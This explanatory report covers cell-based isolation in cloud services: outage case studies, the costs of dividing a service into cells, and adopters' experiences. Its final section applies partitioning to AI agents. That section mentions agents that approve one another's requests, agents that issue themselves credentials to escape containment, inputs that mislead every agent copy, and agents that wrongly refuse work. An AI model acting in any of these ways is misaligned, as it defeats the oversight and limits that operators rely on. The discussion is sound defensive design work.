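Customers expect changes to their settings to take effect quickly. Front Door used to complete a rollout in five to ten minutes, in line with the rest of its industry. If sites receive a change at an even pace and the first crash comes after ten minutes, a ten-minute rollout has already reached every site, a 20-minute rollout half of them, and a 45-minute rollout about 22%. A rollout in expanding waves would reach fewer sites before the crash, because it starts with fewer.

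The rollout also corrupted the fallback copy. After each successful release, Front Door saved the current settings as the "last known good" version, and on 29 October it saved the faulty data this way. A fallback copy only helps if it is older than the fault, and when a fault takes time to cause a crash, a recent copy may already contain it.

In a second *Azure Front Door* post, Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain why recovery took about four and a half hours. Crashed servers normally reload customers' settings from a local copy in about an hour, but another defect discarded that copy. Each server then had to fetch and convert settings from scratch for hundreds of thousands of customers, most of whom had no traffic at that moment.

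Microsoft's main repairs deal with the delay:

- Servers now finish processing new settings before reporting success, so a crash appears within ten seconds at every stage.
- Each server has an isolated process, called the Food Taster, that serves no customers and loads new settings first. In a drill in January 2026, engineers gave it faulty settings. It crashed as intended, the update stopped within about five seconds, and customers' traffic was unaffected.
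- Rollouts became slower, at about 45 minutes after the outage and about 20 by March 2026.

These measures stop faults before they spread, but every site still holds every customer's settings. Microsoft therefore also planned a "micro-cellular" Front Door for June 2026, meant to keep any customer's settings or traffic from affecting other customers. Tiwari and colleagues say ordinary methods, such as giving groups of customers separate hardware, are impractical at edge sites, so they want to use a form of sharding instead.

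### Cloudflare's "Fail Small"

Cloudflare had two global outages soon afterwards, on 18 November and 5 December 2025. The company already released software gradually and watched for harm, but it sent many settings changes to the whole network at once. In November the change was a bot-detection data file that Cloudflare's software couldn't read. In December it was a control flag, which turns a function on or off. Both times, the software was written to expect valid input and couldn't carry on without it.

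Cloudflare responded with an engineering programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which it declared complete in spring 2026. Its central piece is Snapstone, a system that packages a change of settings and releases it like software, in steps, with monitoring and automatic rollback. A team can put any type of setting under Snapstone once someone recognises that type as dangerous. Before Snapstone, teams could release settings gradually, but each had to do much of the work itself, and many didn't.

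If bad data gets through anyway, Cloudflare's software should now keep using the last version that worked. If there isn't one, each product has a plan either to let traffic through with fewer features or to stop it. The plan for the bot detector is to let traffic through.

Cloudflare has also begun running separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, which is close to a cell design. Workers, its service for running customers' code, has several such copies, and the one that serves only free customers receives each change first. Cloudflare says a harmful change to Workers would now affect only a small percentage of free customers before the system reversed it.

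This is a prediction, though a reasonable one for faults that appear quickly. Starting with free customers makes commercial sense, but it is a weaker test of features that only paying customers use. A fault in one of those features would first appear in a later, more important wave. Cloudflare also started more than 50 Workers releases in one week, often with several in progress at once. At Azure, overlapping releases made faults harder to trace.

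Cloudflare found another shared layer in its emergency access. Its engineers use Cloudflare's products to reach the systems they maintain, so a network-wide outage could lock them out of the tools they need to end it. Cloudflare built backup access to 18 key services and practiced using it with more than 200 staff in April 2026.

### Waves that ran together

Releasing an update in waves protects customers only while the waves stay separated in time. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes an incident on 30 September 2026 in which they overlapped. Azure was updating the operating systems of its network gateways, the machines that connect customers' private networks to Azure. These updates normally move gradually through the regions, but a temporary restriction had paused them for one group of gateways. When the restriction expired, a large number of the updates resumed within a short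 time.

Each gateway that restarted had to fetch its settings from its region's control plane. An earlier change had made those control planes slower, and the rush of requests overwhelmed them. Customers in 33 regions had trouble managing their networks over nearly six hours.

Some customers also lost their connections. Azure runs gateways in pairs and updates one at a time, but its health checks marked the first gateway healthy before it had fetched its settings. The update then proceeded to the second, and neither could carry traffic. After about half an hour of failed attempts to fetch settings, the gateways used copies saved on their disks, and the connections returned hours before engineers had repaired the control planes. These last known good settings were sound, unlike those on Front Door a year earlier.

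The regions shared an expiry time and a slower version of the software, although they had separate control planes and no single server or database connected the failures. Microsoft is changing its update process so that paused updates resume in stages.

### Cells that held, and the services behind them

AWS has published two reports of incidents in which a fault stayed within one cell. In one, on 13 June 2023, one of Lambda's cells in Northern Virginia grew larger than any cell had before, which triggered a hidden bug. The cell could no longer prepare new environments for running code, and many requests to it failed for about two hours. AWS reports that Lambda's other cells were not affected.

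The failure happened because the cell had grown to an untested size under ordinary daily traffic, which size limits are meant to prevent. AWS said it would finish limiting every Lambda cell to a well-tested size later that year.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia* describes a similar result on 30 July 2024. AWS had been moving Kinesis cells to a new design one at a time for many months without problems. One cell had an unusual load: a very large number of streams that each held little data. The new software concentrated these streams on a few machines, whose status messages became too large to arrive on time. The software then treated healthy machines as failed and kept moving their work until it overloaded another component. The cell had trouble for almost seven hours, while the other Kinesis cells in the Region ran normally.

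None of the other cells had the same kind of load as this one, so their months of success proved little about it. The gradual release did not catch the fault, but the cell boundary still contained it.

The 2020 Kinesis fault began in the front end that all cells shared and hit the whole Region, whereas the 2024 fault began inside one cell. The back-end cells of 2020 might have contained the 2024 fault too. The two outages suggest that faults inside a cell tend to stay there, but comparing them doesn't show how much the later work on the front end achieved.

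Neither boundary protected the services that used the failed cell. The Lambda failure disrupted sign-in, the AWS web console and Amazon Connect, a service for call centres. The Kinesis cell served only AWS's own services, and its failure affected CloudWatch's log service, Lambda, Redshift and several others. Some customers' programs stopped because they were set to wait until they could write to their logs, but customers who had chosen not to wait avoided this problem.

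A service can choose how it depends on another service's cells. If it sends all its data through one Kinesis cell, a failure in that cell can affect all its customers. If it is divided into ten cells that each use a different Kinesis cell, the same failure affects a tenth of its customers. If each of its ten cells needs all ten Kinesis cells, a failure in any one Kinesis cell can affect every customer.

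### A power cut in London

Some wide outages begin without a bad change. On 20 October 2026 a fault in an underground cable cut the power to a data centre that hosts one of Google's three zones in London. Engineers had already disconnected the second power feed for repairs. The backup generators didn't start, because their controllers detected voltage on the disconnected feed and treated it as a working supply. The site had two controllers in case one failed, but both ran the same logic and failed in the same way.

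Google Cloud gives two main reasons why customers in the other two zones also had problems. Traffic and computing jobs quickly moved out of the failed zone and used up spare capacity in the other two. Control planes that served the whole region also kept calling components in the failed zone and waiting for responses that never came. The main disruption lasted just over six hours.

Details of individual products show how easily a zone boundary can leak:

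- Apigee X, which manages traffic to customers' applications, keeps three copies of its data in three zones. A scheduling error had put two of the three in the zone that lost power, so some clusters lost their majority and returned errors for more than seven hours.
- About 45% of the region's copies of Looker, a data-analysis product, stopped responding at first because Looker depended on two other services that were struggling.
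- In BigQuery, a data warehouse, limits meant to control overload were too broad, and some customers who had nothing to do with the dead zone saw about 1% of certain requests fail.
- Bigtable, a database, worked as designed. Customers who had paid for copies in several zones moved to a healthy one, where there was enough capacity.

Google found no harm outside the London region, so the failure crossed the boundaries within the region but not the region's own boundary. The surge of traffic also supports AWS's caution about moving customers between cells. Moving them was still right in this case because the fault couldn't spread with them, and Bigtable shows that such a move works if spare capacity is already available.

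### How well the shared layers explain the outages

The table lists the incidents in order of date. "Still shared" means the connection through which the harm spread.

| Incident | Divided into | Still shared | Reach | Main change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinesis, November 2020 | Back-end cells | Front end that routed requests | Kinesis across the Region, and services that used it | Faster division of the front end |
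| Lambda, June 2023 | Cells | Other services' dependence on one cell | One cell, plus sign-in, console and others | Limits on cell size |
| Kinesis, July 2024 | Cells | Other services' dependence on one cell | One cell, plus logging and others | More capacity for connections and better tools to shed load |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Regions | Policy data | All Regions | Gradual copying of data |
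| Azure Front Door, 9 October 2025 | Sites, with staged rollout | Customers' settings | Part of the network, mainly in Europe and Africa | No bypassing of safeguards |
| DynamoDB, 19–20 October 2025 | Regions, with three DNS Enactors in each | One DNS plan for the Region | The Region, and some sign-ins elsewhere | Checks on plans and limits on overload |
| Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025 | Sites, with staged rollout | Customers' settings | All applications | Immediate processing, Food Taster, planned micro-cells |
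| Cloudflare, November and December 2025 | Sites, with gradual software releases | Settings sent everywhere at once | Global | Gradual release of settings |
| Azure gateways, September 2026 | Regions | Timing of updates and slow software | 33 regions | Staged restart of paused updates |
| Google London, October 2026 | Zones | Spare capacity and regional control planes | One region | More failover testing and separate placement of copies |

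Six of the eleven outages fit the explanation closely, because a shared layer carried the fault to every partition below it. These were the Kinesis outage of 2020, the DynamoDB outage, Google's outage of June 2025, the Front Door outage of 29 October and both Cloudflare outages. In the Front Door outage of 9 October, the fault spread the same way but stopped before reaching every partition. None of the eleven outages involved several partitions failing by coincidence. This agrees with the Cloud Uptime Archive's finding that configuration errors are the most common cause of outages that span several regions.

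That explanation doesn't fully account for the other four incidents. In the Lambda outage and the Kinesis outage of 2024, the failed service's own shared layers worked, and the harm spread because other services relied on a single cell. In London, part of the harm spread through a surge of demand. The Azure gateways shared a schedule and a software version, which wouldn't appear on a diagram of the system. A better explanation is that shared layers determine the blast radius within a service, while dependence on that service determines how far the harm spreads beyond it.

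Sign-in failures didn't start any of these outages, but they spread the harm in three of AWS's, through Cognito in 2020, temporary credentials in 2023 and user logins in 2025. The outages also affected the operators' own tools for repair and communication. AWS and Google struggled to update their status pages, and AWS's support site locked out customers during the DynamoDB outage. It had moved to another Region, but an account system sent it invalid responses, and the site was prepared only for getting no response.

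### Why these reports cannot give a success rate

Operators mostly publish reports on failures that many people noticed. AWS commits to publishing a summary when an issue has a broad and significant effect on customers, and it lists only six events from November 2020 to October 2025. If a cell failure harms 2% of one service's customers for twenty minutes, the public will probably never read about it. Even the Lambda and Kinesis faults that stayed within their cells are probably listed only because other services passed the harm on.

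Suppose that partitions contain 95% of faults, and that operators write public reports on only 1% of those faults but on 90% of the faults that cross partitions. About 83% of the reports will then describe a partition that failed. A reader who relied on these reports alone would think partitions fail most of the time, even though they contain 19 out of 20 faults.

The same reports could also come from a service with a much worse design. A service with 100 faults a year, five of which cross its partitions, could publish the same five reports as a service with only five faults, all of which cross.

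Counting entries on a status page doesn't solve this, because the count leaves out the share of customers affected, which is what partitioning is supposed to change. The newsletter Last Week in AWS criticises a company that called Northern Virginia the least reliable AWS Region because it had the most listed outages. The Region has about 100 separate facilities, and an outage in one part of it leaves many customers untouched.

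Selection also affects the test of the shared-layer explanation, because a fault that stays in one cell rarely becomes public. A collection of public reports will therefore contain many faults that involve shared layers, even if most faults never touch one. The reports are strong evidence that settings, names and routers can carry a fault across partitions, and they show in detail how this happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often. To make that estimate possible, an operator would have to publish every fault above some small size, with the share of customers it harmed and whether it spread beyond the cell where it began.

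## What the isolation costs

AWS writes that shuffle sharding "usually comes at no additional cost", but it lists four disadvantages of cells: a more complex architecture, high infrastructure costs, the need for special tools and practices to run many cells, and the need for a routing layer.

Shuffle sharding adds little expense because it uses workers the service already has, and customers still share them. The operator must track the assignments and may have to accept side effects, such as slightly slower answers in Route 53. By contrast, each cell is a copy of the whole service, including its database, and other cells cannot use its idle machines.

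But AWS also writes that a service with 30 hosts may still need only 30 after engineers regroup them into cells and add a router. This works if the hosts have enough idle capacity. An undivided fleet of 30 can run at up to 97% of its capacity and still survive the loss of one host. Ten cells of three can run at only 67%, because the two remaining hosts in a cell must do the work of three. An operator whose hosts normally run at half their capacity can therefore regroup them without buying more. At 80%, ten cells would each need a fourth host, for a total of 40, but five cells of six would need only the original 30. Ten cells also need ten databases, which cost extra even if the number of hosts stays the same.

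### The price of separate pools

Customers rarely all peak at once, so one shared pool of machines needs less spare capacity than several separate pools. Suppose a service has 100 customers whose loads vary independently, each with a mean of 10 units and a standard deviation of 5. The operator buys enough capacity for the mean plus three standard deviations.

- In one pool, the mean load is 1,000 and the standard deviation is 5 × √100 = 50. The pool needs 1,000 + 150 = 1,150 units.
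- In a cell of ten customers, the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 5 × √10, or about 15.8. Each cell needs about 147.4 units, and ten cells need 1,474, which is 28% more than the pool.

With *n* equal cells, the total is 1,000 + 150√*n*. The table also shows the result for a service with 10,000 such customers.

| Cells | Customers harmed when one cell fails | Extra capacity with 100 customers | Extra capacity with 10,000 customers |
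|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 25% | 13% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 3% |
| 20 | 5% | 45% | 5% |
| 100 | 1% | 117% | 13% |

Lost pooling is therefore mostly a problem for services with few customers, or with a few customers who account for most of the load.

Customers' loads usually rise and fall together to some extent, which makes the difference smaller. If the correlation between any two customers is ρ, the standard deviation for *m* customers is 5 × √(*m*[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]). With 100 customers and a correlation of 0.1, one pool needs 1,495 units and ten cells need 1,654, or 11% more. At 0.5, the cells need only 2% more. At 1, both arrangements need 2,500 units. A service whose customers all arrive on Friday evening therefore needs few extra machines to divide them into cells, though it needs many for its peak either way.

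The difference grows if customers whose demand peaks at similar times share a cell. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 within each cell and zero between cells, as it might be if each cell served a different time zone. One pool would then need 1,352 units and ten cells would need 2,112, or 56% more. Mixing time zones within each cell avoids most of this.

Each cell also has fixed costs, such as load balancers and a standby database. If these come to 20 units per cell, ten cells need 1,674 units and one pool needs 1,170, so the difference for 100 independent customers rises from 28% to 43%. Fixed costs grow in proportion to the number of cells, while the cost of lost pooling grows with the square root of that number. Here, fixed costs exceed the cost of lost pooling at about 42 cells. AWS advises operators to calculate the cost of each cell before choosing its size, and suggests that discount plans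 such as reserved servers can help reduce the difference.

An operator can also separate only part of the system. *A Multi-Tenant Framework for Cloud Container Services* (Zheng, Zhuang and Guo, 2021) describes a method developed at Alibaba. Giving every customer a dedicated Kubernetes cluster would leave many machines underused, so the method gives each customer a separate control plane and lets all customers share the machines beneath. In a test with 100 control planes, creating 10,000 pods (the units in which Kubernetes runs software) took about 23 seconds, compared with about 18 seconds when all requests went straight to the shared cluster.

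The saving comes with a new shared layer, a single program that copies every customer's instructions to the shared cluster. A fault in that program could reach every customer, despite the separate control planes. Zheng and colleagues decided against running one instance per customer because it would waste resources. Whenever the shared cluster's central server restarted, all the instances would also have to fetch its records again, which could flood it with requests.

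### Costs in engineers' time

Gradual releases protect customers from new bugs but also make them wait longer for fixes. In the earlier example, 20 cells receive a change in waves of 1, 3, 6 and 10, with 12 hours between waves. If that change fixes a bug that is already harming every customer, the bug harms the average customer for an extra 27 hours. With half an hour between waves, as for an urgent security fix, the average wait is still 68 minutes.

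The order of the waves also matters to customers. GitLab's *Cells*, a design document for the company's software-development platform, groups cells into rings, and Ring 2 receives changes after Ring 1. Customers in later rings get more protection from new bugs, but they also wait longer for every fix unless engineers make an exception.

Engineers need separate charts and alarms for each cell. If one cell in 20 fails 10% of its requests, the error rate for the whole service rises by only half a percentage point, which they could easily miss. The extra alarms bring more false alarms. If an undivided service has 40 alarms and each goes off wrongly once a year, it has 40 false alarms a year. With 20 cells and 40 alarms per cell, it has 800, or more than two a day.

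Requests that need data from every cell become less reliable and slower. If each of 20 cells is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, a report that needs all of them succeeds only about 98% of the time. If each cell is slow to answer one request in 100, about 18% of such reports must wait for at least one slow cell.

Someone also has to decide which customers to group together and move them as they grow. AWS calls this allocation a "core competency" for services that store a lot of data, because it involves forecasting each customer's growth and weighing the downsides of every move.

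Forecasts can be badly wrong for the largest customers. On Roblox, an online platform for games made by its users, the record for simultaneous players in one game was 2.8 million until Grow a Garden took off in spring 2025 and peaked at more than 21 million within three months. Roblox (2026) reports that this surge increased traffic to its largest Redis cluster, a group of servers that keep frequently used data in memory, tenfold, while traffic to its caches as a whole only tripled. Tripling the capacity of every cluster would have provided enough in total, but the busiest cluster would have had less than a third of what it needed. Roblox instead moved its most critical services to a design with more than 6,000 nodes, far beyond the limit of a single cluster.

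### What three adopters report

Slack, Roblox and American Express have all described their moves to cells. Their reasons differ, and so do their cells.

Slack, a workplace messaging service, moved to a cell-based architecture because of a faulty network link. On 30 June 2021, the link between one Availability Zone and several others failed intermittently for 48 minutes, and again for nine minutes later that day. Servers inside the zone could still reach each other, but the zone appeared unavailable to servers outside it. One Slack request can trigger hundreds of calls to other servers, so a fault in one zone produced errors for users everywhere. The engineers could see which zone was at fault but had no simple control for taking it out of use.

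Slack considered adding such a switch to every program that calls another, but it would have had to write the switch in four programming languages and change open-source software it doesn't control. Slack instead made each zone a cell, in which services communicate only with other services in the same zone. Engineers can move all traffic out of a zone by changing one setting where users' requests arrive. Building cells probably took less work than adding the switches would have.

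Roblox adopted cells because of a 73-hour outage in October 2021, which began in one component and spread to the whole platform. American Express began modernizing its payment system in 2018. According to the newsletter ByteByteGo, which interviewed American Express engineer Ben Cane, the older system ran on hardware built to keep running, but cloud servers can disappear for reasons outside the company's control.

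The projects took years. Slack spent about 18 months moving its most critical user-facing services. By December 2023, Roblox was running more than 70% of its back-end traffic in cells at peak times, but only about 30,000 of its nearly 145,000 machines were in cells (Roblox, 2023). It expected the remaining work to take all of 2024 and possibly part of 2025. Roblox's *How The Infrastructure Group Drives The Future of Everything We Do* (2024) reports 34 cells. If these were as large as the 2023 cells, about 1,400 machines each, they held roughly a third of the fleet. Roblox (2025) still described the move as a transition in June 2025, more than three and a half years after the outage.

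Roblox's account supports AWS's claim that an operator can build cells from existing machines. Roblox built its first cells from a small number of machines it had bought for future growth. It moved services into them, then wiped the freed machines and turned them into more cells. This saved money on hardware but took a lot of work. The freed machines were scattered around the data centres, and engineers had to rearrange them so cells would match the physical boundaries of likely failures. They also had to rewrite services that relied on details of the old infrastructure.

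Slack's main hardware cost is spare capacity, but this isn't really a cost of cells, because an undivided service would need the same reserve to survive the loss of a zone. According to the podcast Tern Stories, emptying one zone removed a third of the site's capacity, which made engineers reluctant to do it during the 2021 incident. If the three zones are equal, emptying one gives each of the other two 50% more work, so none should normally run above two-thirds of its capacity.

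The American Express account is more open about what the company gave up. American Express' *Cell-Based Architecture for Resilient Payment Systems* (2026) acknowledges that cells often increase complexity and management work, and ByteByteGo adds more specific costs:

- Engineers sometimes have to build the same service again in several cells, and preventing links between cells gets harder as the platform grows.
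- Each cell stores its monitoring data locally before sending it on, so the company-wide view is always behind.
- When the router's buffer for log records is full, it drops records rather than delay payments. These are records for general monitoring, not the payment records themselves.
- Data reaches other cells with a delay. If a payment needs data that a cell can't confirm is up to date, American Express may reject the payment.

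If part of a cell fails while processing a payment, the router sends the original request to a healthy cell, which starts over. This repeats a few hundred milliseconds of work, but it means cells never have to share unfinished payments. The router can do this only until the payment has gone to an outside institution, such as the bank that issued the card. Each payment also carries a unique number so later systems can recognize and discard duplicates.

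Slack, American Express and Roblox all move work from a failing cell to a healthy one, or plan to, although AWS did not design its cells for this. This approach works well for the network fault at Slack and the disappearing servers at American Express. It is riskier with a poison request, which Roblox calls a "query of death". Roblox said in 2023 that it still needed a way to move good traffic while stopping harmful traffic.

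| | Slack | Roblox | American Express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | About 18 months for the most critical user-facing services | Still in transition in June 2025 | Modernization began in 2018 |
| Cells | One per Availability Zone | 34 in 2024 | Several, none spanning two regions |
| Capacity | Emptying a zone removes a third | Cells built mostly from existing machines | Some services duplicated |
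| Reported result | Traffic can leave a zone in steps of 1% | 125 million more hours of use a month | Smaller failures and less delay |

The results are weaker evidence than they look. Roblox compares the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2022 and credits the change to all its reliability work, which included building a second data centre. Slack describes a new ability but doesn't report fewer outages. American Express argues that payments are faster because they depend on fewer outside systems. This is plausible, but a comparison with its old platform would also reflect eight years of other changes. ByteByteGo concedes that running more independent units arguably causes more individual failures, though smaller ones.

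These accounts also all come from the firms themselves or their engineers, and all three firms stuck with cells. Companies that decided against cells after estimating the cost, or gave up partway through adopting them, have less reason to write about it, so published accounts probably make cells look more successful and affordable than they are.

The closest thing to a reversal is Slack's earlier change to its databases, which involved shards rather than cells. According to Slack's *Unified Grid*, the product for large companies stored some data by workspace (one team's area) and some by organization, so the software had to query both shards. Over time, many users joined several workspaces, and they missed activity because the product was built around one workspace at a time. Slack began dividing some data in other ways while moving to Vitess, a system that spreads a database over many servers.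 The move started in 2017, and Slack expected to finish it at the end of 2020. A partition key that fits well at first can fit poorly once customers change their habits, and replacing it is a large project.

### When the cost is worth paying

AWS recommends cells for services where any downtime does great harm, financial systems that matter to economic stability, extremely large systems, and services with customers who need a dedicated copy. It also recommends them for services that must recover within 30 seconds and lose less than five seconds of data, but meeting those targets also requires the operator to pay for replicas.

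Whether cells are worth paying for depends mainly on how much a service's total outages cost and how many of them cells would contain. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on servers. Ten cells would add $1 million (10%) to that and require ten more engineers at $300,000 each, for a total of $4 million a year. The company has two total outages a year from bad changes or harmful requests, and each costs $3 million. If cells contained every such outage and cut its cost by 90%, they would save $5.4 million a year. To pay for themselves, they would have to contain at least 74% of these outages.

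A company a tenth of that size could save at most $540,000 a year. After spending $100,000 on extra servers, it would have $440,000 left, which would pay for only about one and a half engineers to build and run the cells. That is unlikely to be enough. Cells make more sense for a small service if a total outage does damage out of proportion to its length, for example by stopping payments across a country.

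The 74% is hard to check in advance, because operators don't publish how often their cells stop a fault from spreading. A company can look at the causes of its own past outages. If most of them came from settings sent everywhere at once, cells would have stopped few of them from spreading, and releasing settings gradually would probably have prevented more harm for less money. If most came from overload, harmful requests or damaged data, cells are a better investment. AWS advises running more than one cell from the first day, so that engineers learn early what operating several involves. In the example with 100 customers, two cells need about 5% more capacity than one pool, before fixed costs, and halve the number of customers that a fault confined to one cell can harm.

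## How partitions could be applied to automated agents

Running an online service in cells requires extra servers, databases and engineers. A cell for an AI agent could cost less, because it would consist mostly of permissions. The operator decides which accounts the agent may change, what data it may read and how much it may spend, and separate software enforces those limits.

### What an agent's cell would contain

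Suppose a shop has 50,000 customer accounts and uses an automated agent to correct addresses, change orders and pay refunds. It runs 50 copies of the agent and assigns 1,000 accounts to each. Each copy has its own credentials, the digital keys that other systems check. The customer database accepts them only for that copy's accounts, so an attempt to change an order on any other account returns an error.

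| In an online service | For agents |
|---|---|
| Cell | One copy of the agent, with its own accounts, data, credentials, network access and spending limit |
| Partition key | The customer number that decides which copy gets a task |
| Cell router | The program that hands each task to a copy |
| Control plane | The system that creates copies, issues credentials and sets limits |
| Poison request | An input that misleads every copy that reads it |
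| Wave | Permission to repeat an action in further cells after a wait |

If one copy of the agent decides to rewrite all its customers' postcodes in a new format, it may do so in its own cell. The other copies may make the same change only after a wait, and only if nobody has noticed harm. Releasing changes in waves like this also suits new versions of the model, new instructions and documents that every copy consults. It suits everyday tasks poorly because they differ from customer to customer, and emails from outside don't pass through the operator's release system.

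An ordinary server stays in its cell partly because its code is not written to reach outside it. An agent chooses its own next step, so its limits must hold even when it takes actions that nobody planned. The control plane needs the most protection, since an agent that can issue itself new credentials is not confined to its cell.

### A bound on the harm

A simple formula limits the damage:

records harmed ≤ cells triggered × min(action rate × detection delay, cell size)

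The action rate is the number of records one copy can change per minute. The detection delay is the time from the first harmful change until the operator stops the copy. Suppose each copy in the shop makes 20 changes a minute, each to a different account.

| Time until the operator stops it | One faulty copy, no cells | One faulty copy in a cell | One input misleads all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
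| 30 minutes | 600 accounts | 600 | 30,000 |
| 50 minutes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| 3 hours | 3,600 | 1,000 | 50,000 |

For the first 50 minutes, the harm from one faulty copy depends only on its speed limit, not on the size of its cell. If the shop usually notices trouble within half an hour, cells reduce the harm only if they hold fewer than 600 accounts. The shop could also slow the agents down. At two changes a minute, a faulty copy would harm only 60 accounts in half an hour, but a useful change to all 1,000 accounts would take more than eight hours.

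The cell matters much more if one action can change many records. If a copy has a tool that updates every account it can reach, it can harm all 1,000 with one call, so the speed limit and quick detection don't help.

Releasing an agent's change in waves limits how many cells it can harm before the shop notices a problem. Suppose the shop allows a harmful change in waves of 1, 4, 15 and 30 cells, an hour apart. If the shop notices after 30 minutes, the change has harmed 600 accounts, instead of the 30,000 it would have harmed by then if released to all 50 cells at once. If the shop takes three hours to notice, the change has harmed all 20,000 accounts in the first three waves. With four hours between waves, it would have harmed only the 1,000 accounts in the first cell.

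### Why shuffle sharding transfers badly

Shuffle sharding protects availability because a customer needs only one healthy worker. But if a worker can damage data, one bad worker is enough to harm the customer, and a retry on a healthy worker doesn't undo the damage.

When customers are spread evenly and each is assigned *k* of *n* workers, any one worker serves *k*/*n* of the customers. With two of eight workers per customer, each worker appears in 7 of the 28 possible pairs, so a bad worker can damage the data of 25% of customers. A bad worker in a fixed shard of two also reaches 25%. Shuffle sharding therefore adds no protection against a bad worker, although its 28 possible pairs cut the effect of a poison request to about 4%.

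With larger shards, fewer customers lose service when workers crash, but one bad worker reaches more customers. If each customer is assigned four of eight workers, one bad worker reaches half of all customers.

Shuffle sharding can let one failure harm more customers than fixed shards would. Suppose one customer's request misleads both of that customer's workers, and they damage the data of everyone they serve. Of the 28 pairs, 13 include at least one of those two workers, so the damage reaches 46% of customers, compared with 25% under fixed shards.

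Shuffle sharding is still useful against agents that send too many requests. A server can treat such an agent like any other heavy sender and confine it to a few queues, as Kubernetes does. That protects other users' access to the server, but not the records the agent has permission to change.

### Requiring several agents to agree

The combinations become useful again if a change needs the approval of several agents. Suppose a separate program makes a change only after at least *m* of the customer's *k* agents have proposed it. A bad agent then can't do damage alone, but an agent that stays silent or wrongly refuses can block useful work. The table gives the average share of customers affected in a fleet of eight agents.

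| Rule for making a change | 1 bad agent: damage | 2 bad agents: damage | 1 silent agent: blocked | 2 silent agents: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two agents | 25% | 46% | 0% | 3.6% |
| Both of two agents | 0% | 3.6% | 25% | 46% |
| Two of three agents | 0% | 11% | 0% | 11% |

If two agents must both approve a change, one faulty agent can't cause damage alone, but it can block the change. Requiring approval from two of three agents is a reasonable compromise because it tolerates one agent that wrongly approves or wrongly blocks changes, though the shop pays for three agents to consider every change.

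These figures assume that the agents fail independently. Suppose each agent would make the same wrong change in 1% of cases. If their errors are independent, at least two of three are wrong in about 0.03% of cases. If a tenth of each agent's errors come from something all three share, such as a misleading document, that rises to about 0.12%, and the shared cause accounts for most of those cases. Physalia's seven nodes had the same weakness, because one poisonous update could crash them all.

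The approvals must also be separate decisions. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a warning in an industry analysis that the arrangement fails when agents can route approvals through one another. If one agent can persuade another to approve its request, both approvals may reflect only the first agent's judgement.

### Proposals for isolating agents

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 describe many parts of such a cell, although they usually build the boundary around a task or a session rather than a fixed group of customers. Brooker (2026), in *Agent Safety is a Box*, argues that the boundary must be outside the agent. People use agents because they are flexible and can deal with surprises, and this same flexibility makes it hard to guarantee anything by shaping how an agent reasons. His design for agents in the cloud has four parts:

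1. Each session runs in its own isolated environment.
2. Network controls block all traffic from that environment except to one gateway.
3. The gateway offers the agent only the tools that the operator has chosen.
4. Before each tool call, the gateway checks a written policy that the agent can't change.

Brooker gives the example of an agent that pays refunds. His sample policy permits any refund below $500. At 20 refunds a minute, that rule alone would let a faulty agent pay out almost $300,000 in half an hour. He also describes a stricter rule that allows one refund per order, up to the purchase price. In a cell of 1,000 accounts, the stricter rule would limit the loss to what those customers had paid, and a daily spending limit could lower it further.

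Brooker acknowledges that the box also depends on tools having no unexpected side effects, and he leaves systems of several agents for later posts. He works for AWS, which sells the products in his design. Microsoft similarly concludes that controls should be placed outside the agent's reach. It adds that an agent shared by readers, operators and administrators must handle several levels of authority at once. A separate copy for each role would make those levels easier to keep apart.

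*How we contain Claude across products* explains why Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts so much effort into containment. Its coding agent originally asked users to approve each risky step, and they approved about 93% of the requests. Users became less attentive as they saw more requests. Anthropic then added a sandbox that let the agent write files in its workspace but blocked network access by default, and permission requests fell by 84%.

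Anthropic uses three kinds of enclosure, and their costs differ:

- A temporary container on Anthropic's servers exists for one session. Little outside it is at risk, but the agent can't reach the user's own files or keep a lasting workspace.
- A sandbox on the user's computer starts quickly and lets the agent work on real projects. Users must still judge requests to go beyond it, which requires some technical knowledge.
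- A virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, shows the agent only the folders the user has chosen. It takes longer to start, and in the first version the agent stopped working whenever the machine failed to start.

The chosen folder works like a cell's data. A faulty agent could damage everything in the folder unless the user has made it read-only, but the agent shouldn't be able to reach the rest of the disk.

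Isolation also slows agents down. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews several designs, including IsolateGPT, which separates the third-party components an agent uses. Its reported overhead was below 30% on most tested queries. Another design groups an agent's actions into reversible units, and every reversal succeeded in the design's own evaluation. Reversal could reduce the number of records that stay damaged, but it can't recall an email or a payment that has left the sandbox.

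### Narrower permissions for each task

A cell could be as small as one task. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) proposes AgentSandbox, a system that creates separate agents for specific tasks and uses a filter to give each agent only the data its task requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends permissions that change with the task, with explicit authorization for any extra access. It makes isolation the responsibility of whoever controls the product, which may be the agent's developer or the company deploying it.

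In the shop, an agent created for one customer's request could change only that customer's account. An isolated mistake would then harm one account instead of hundreds, but the restriction protects much less against an input that misleads every agent. If the shop handles 1,000 tasks with that input a minute, 30,000 accounts would still be harmed in half an hour, because each new task exposes another customer's account to the same error.

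Agents can also hand work to other agents, so limiting one agent is not enough. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a budget that only shrinks as work passes down the chain. Each resource has a score between 0 and 1 for the harm it could cause. An agent may use a resource only if the agent's permissions allow it and the resource's score does not exceed the remaining budget. If the main agent starts with 0.5 and uses 0.2, a sub-agent inherits 0.3. After using a resource with a score of 0.25, that sub-agent has 0.05 left.

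Muruaga proves that no agent in a chain can reach more than the agent above it. The proof requires that whatever an agent's predecessor has already spent counts against that agent's budget. With several sub-agents, the operator also has to add up their spending. If ten sub-agents each treated a remaining budget of 0.3 as their own, they could together spend 3.0.

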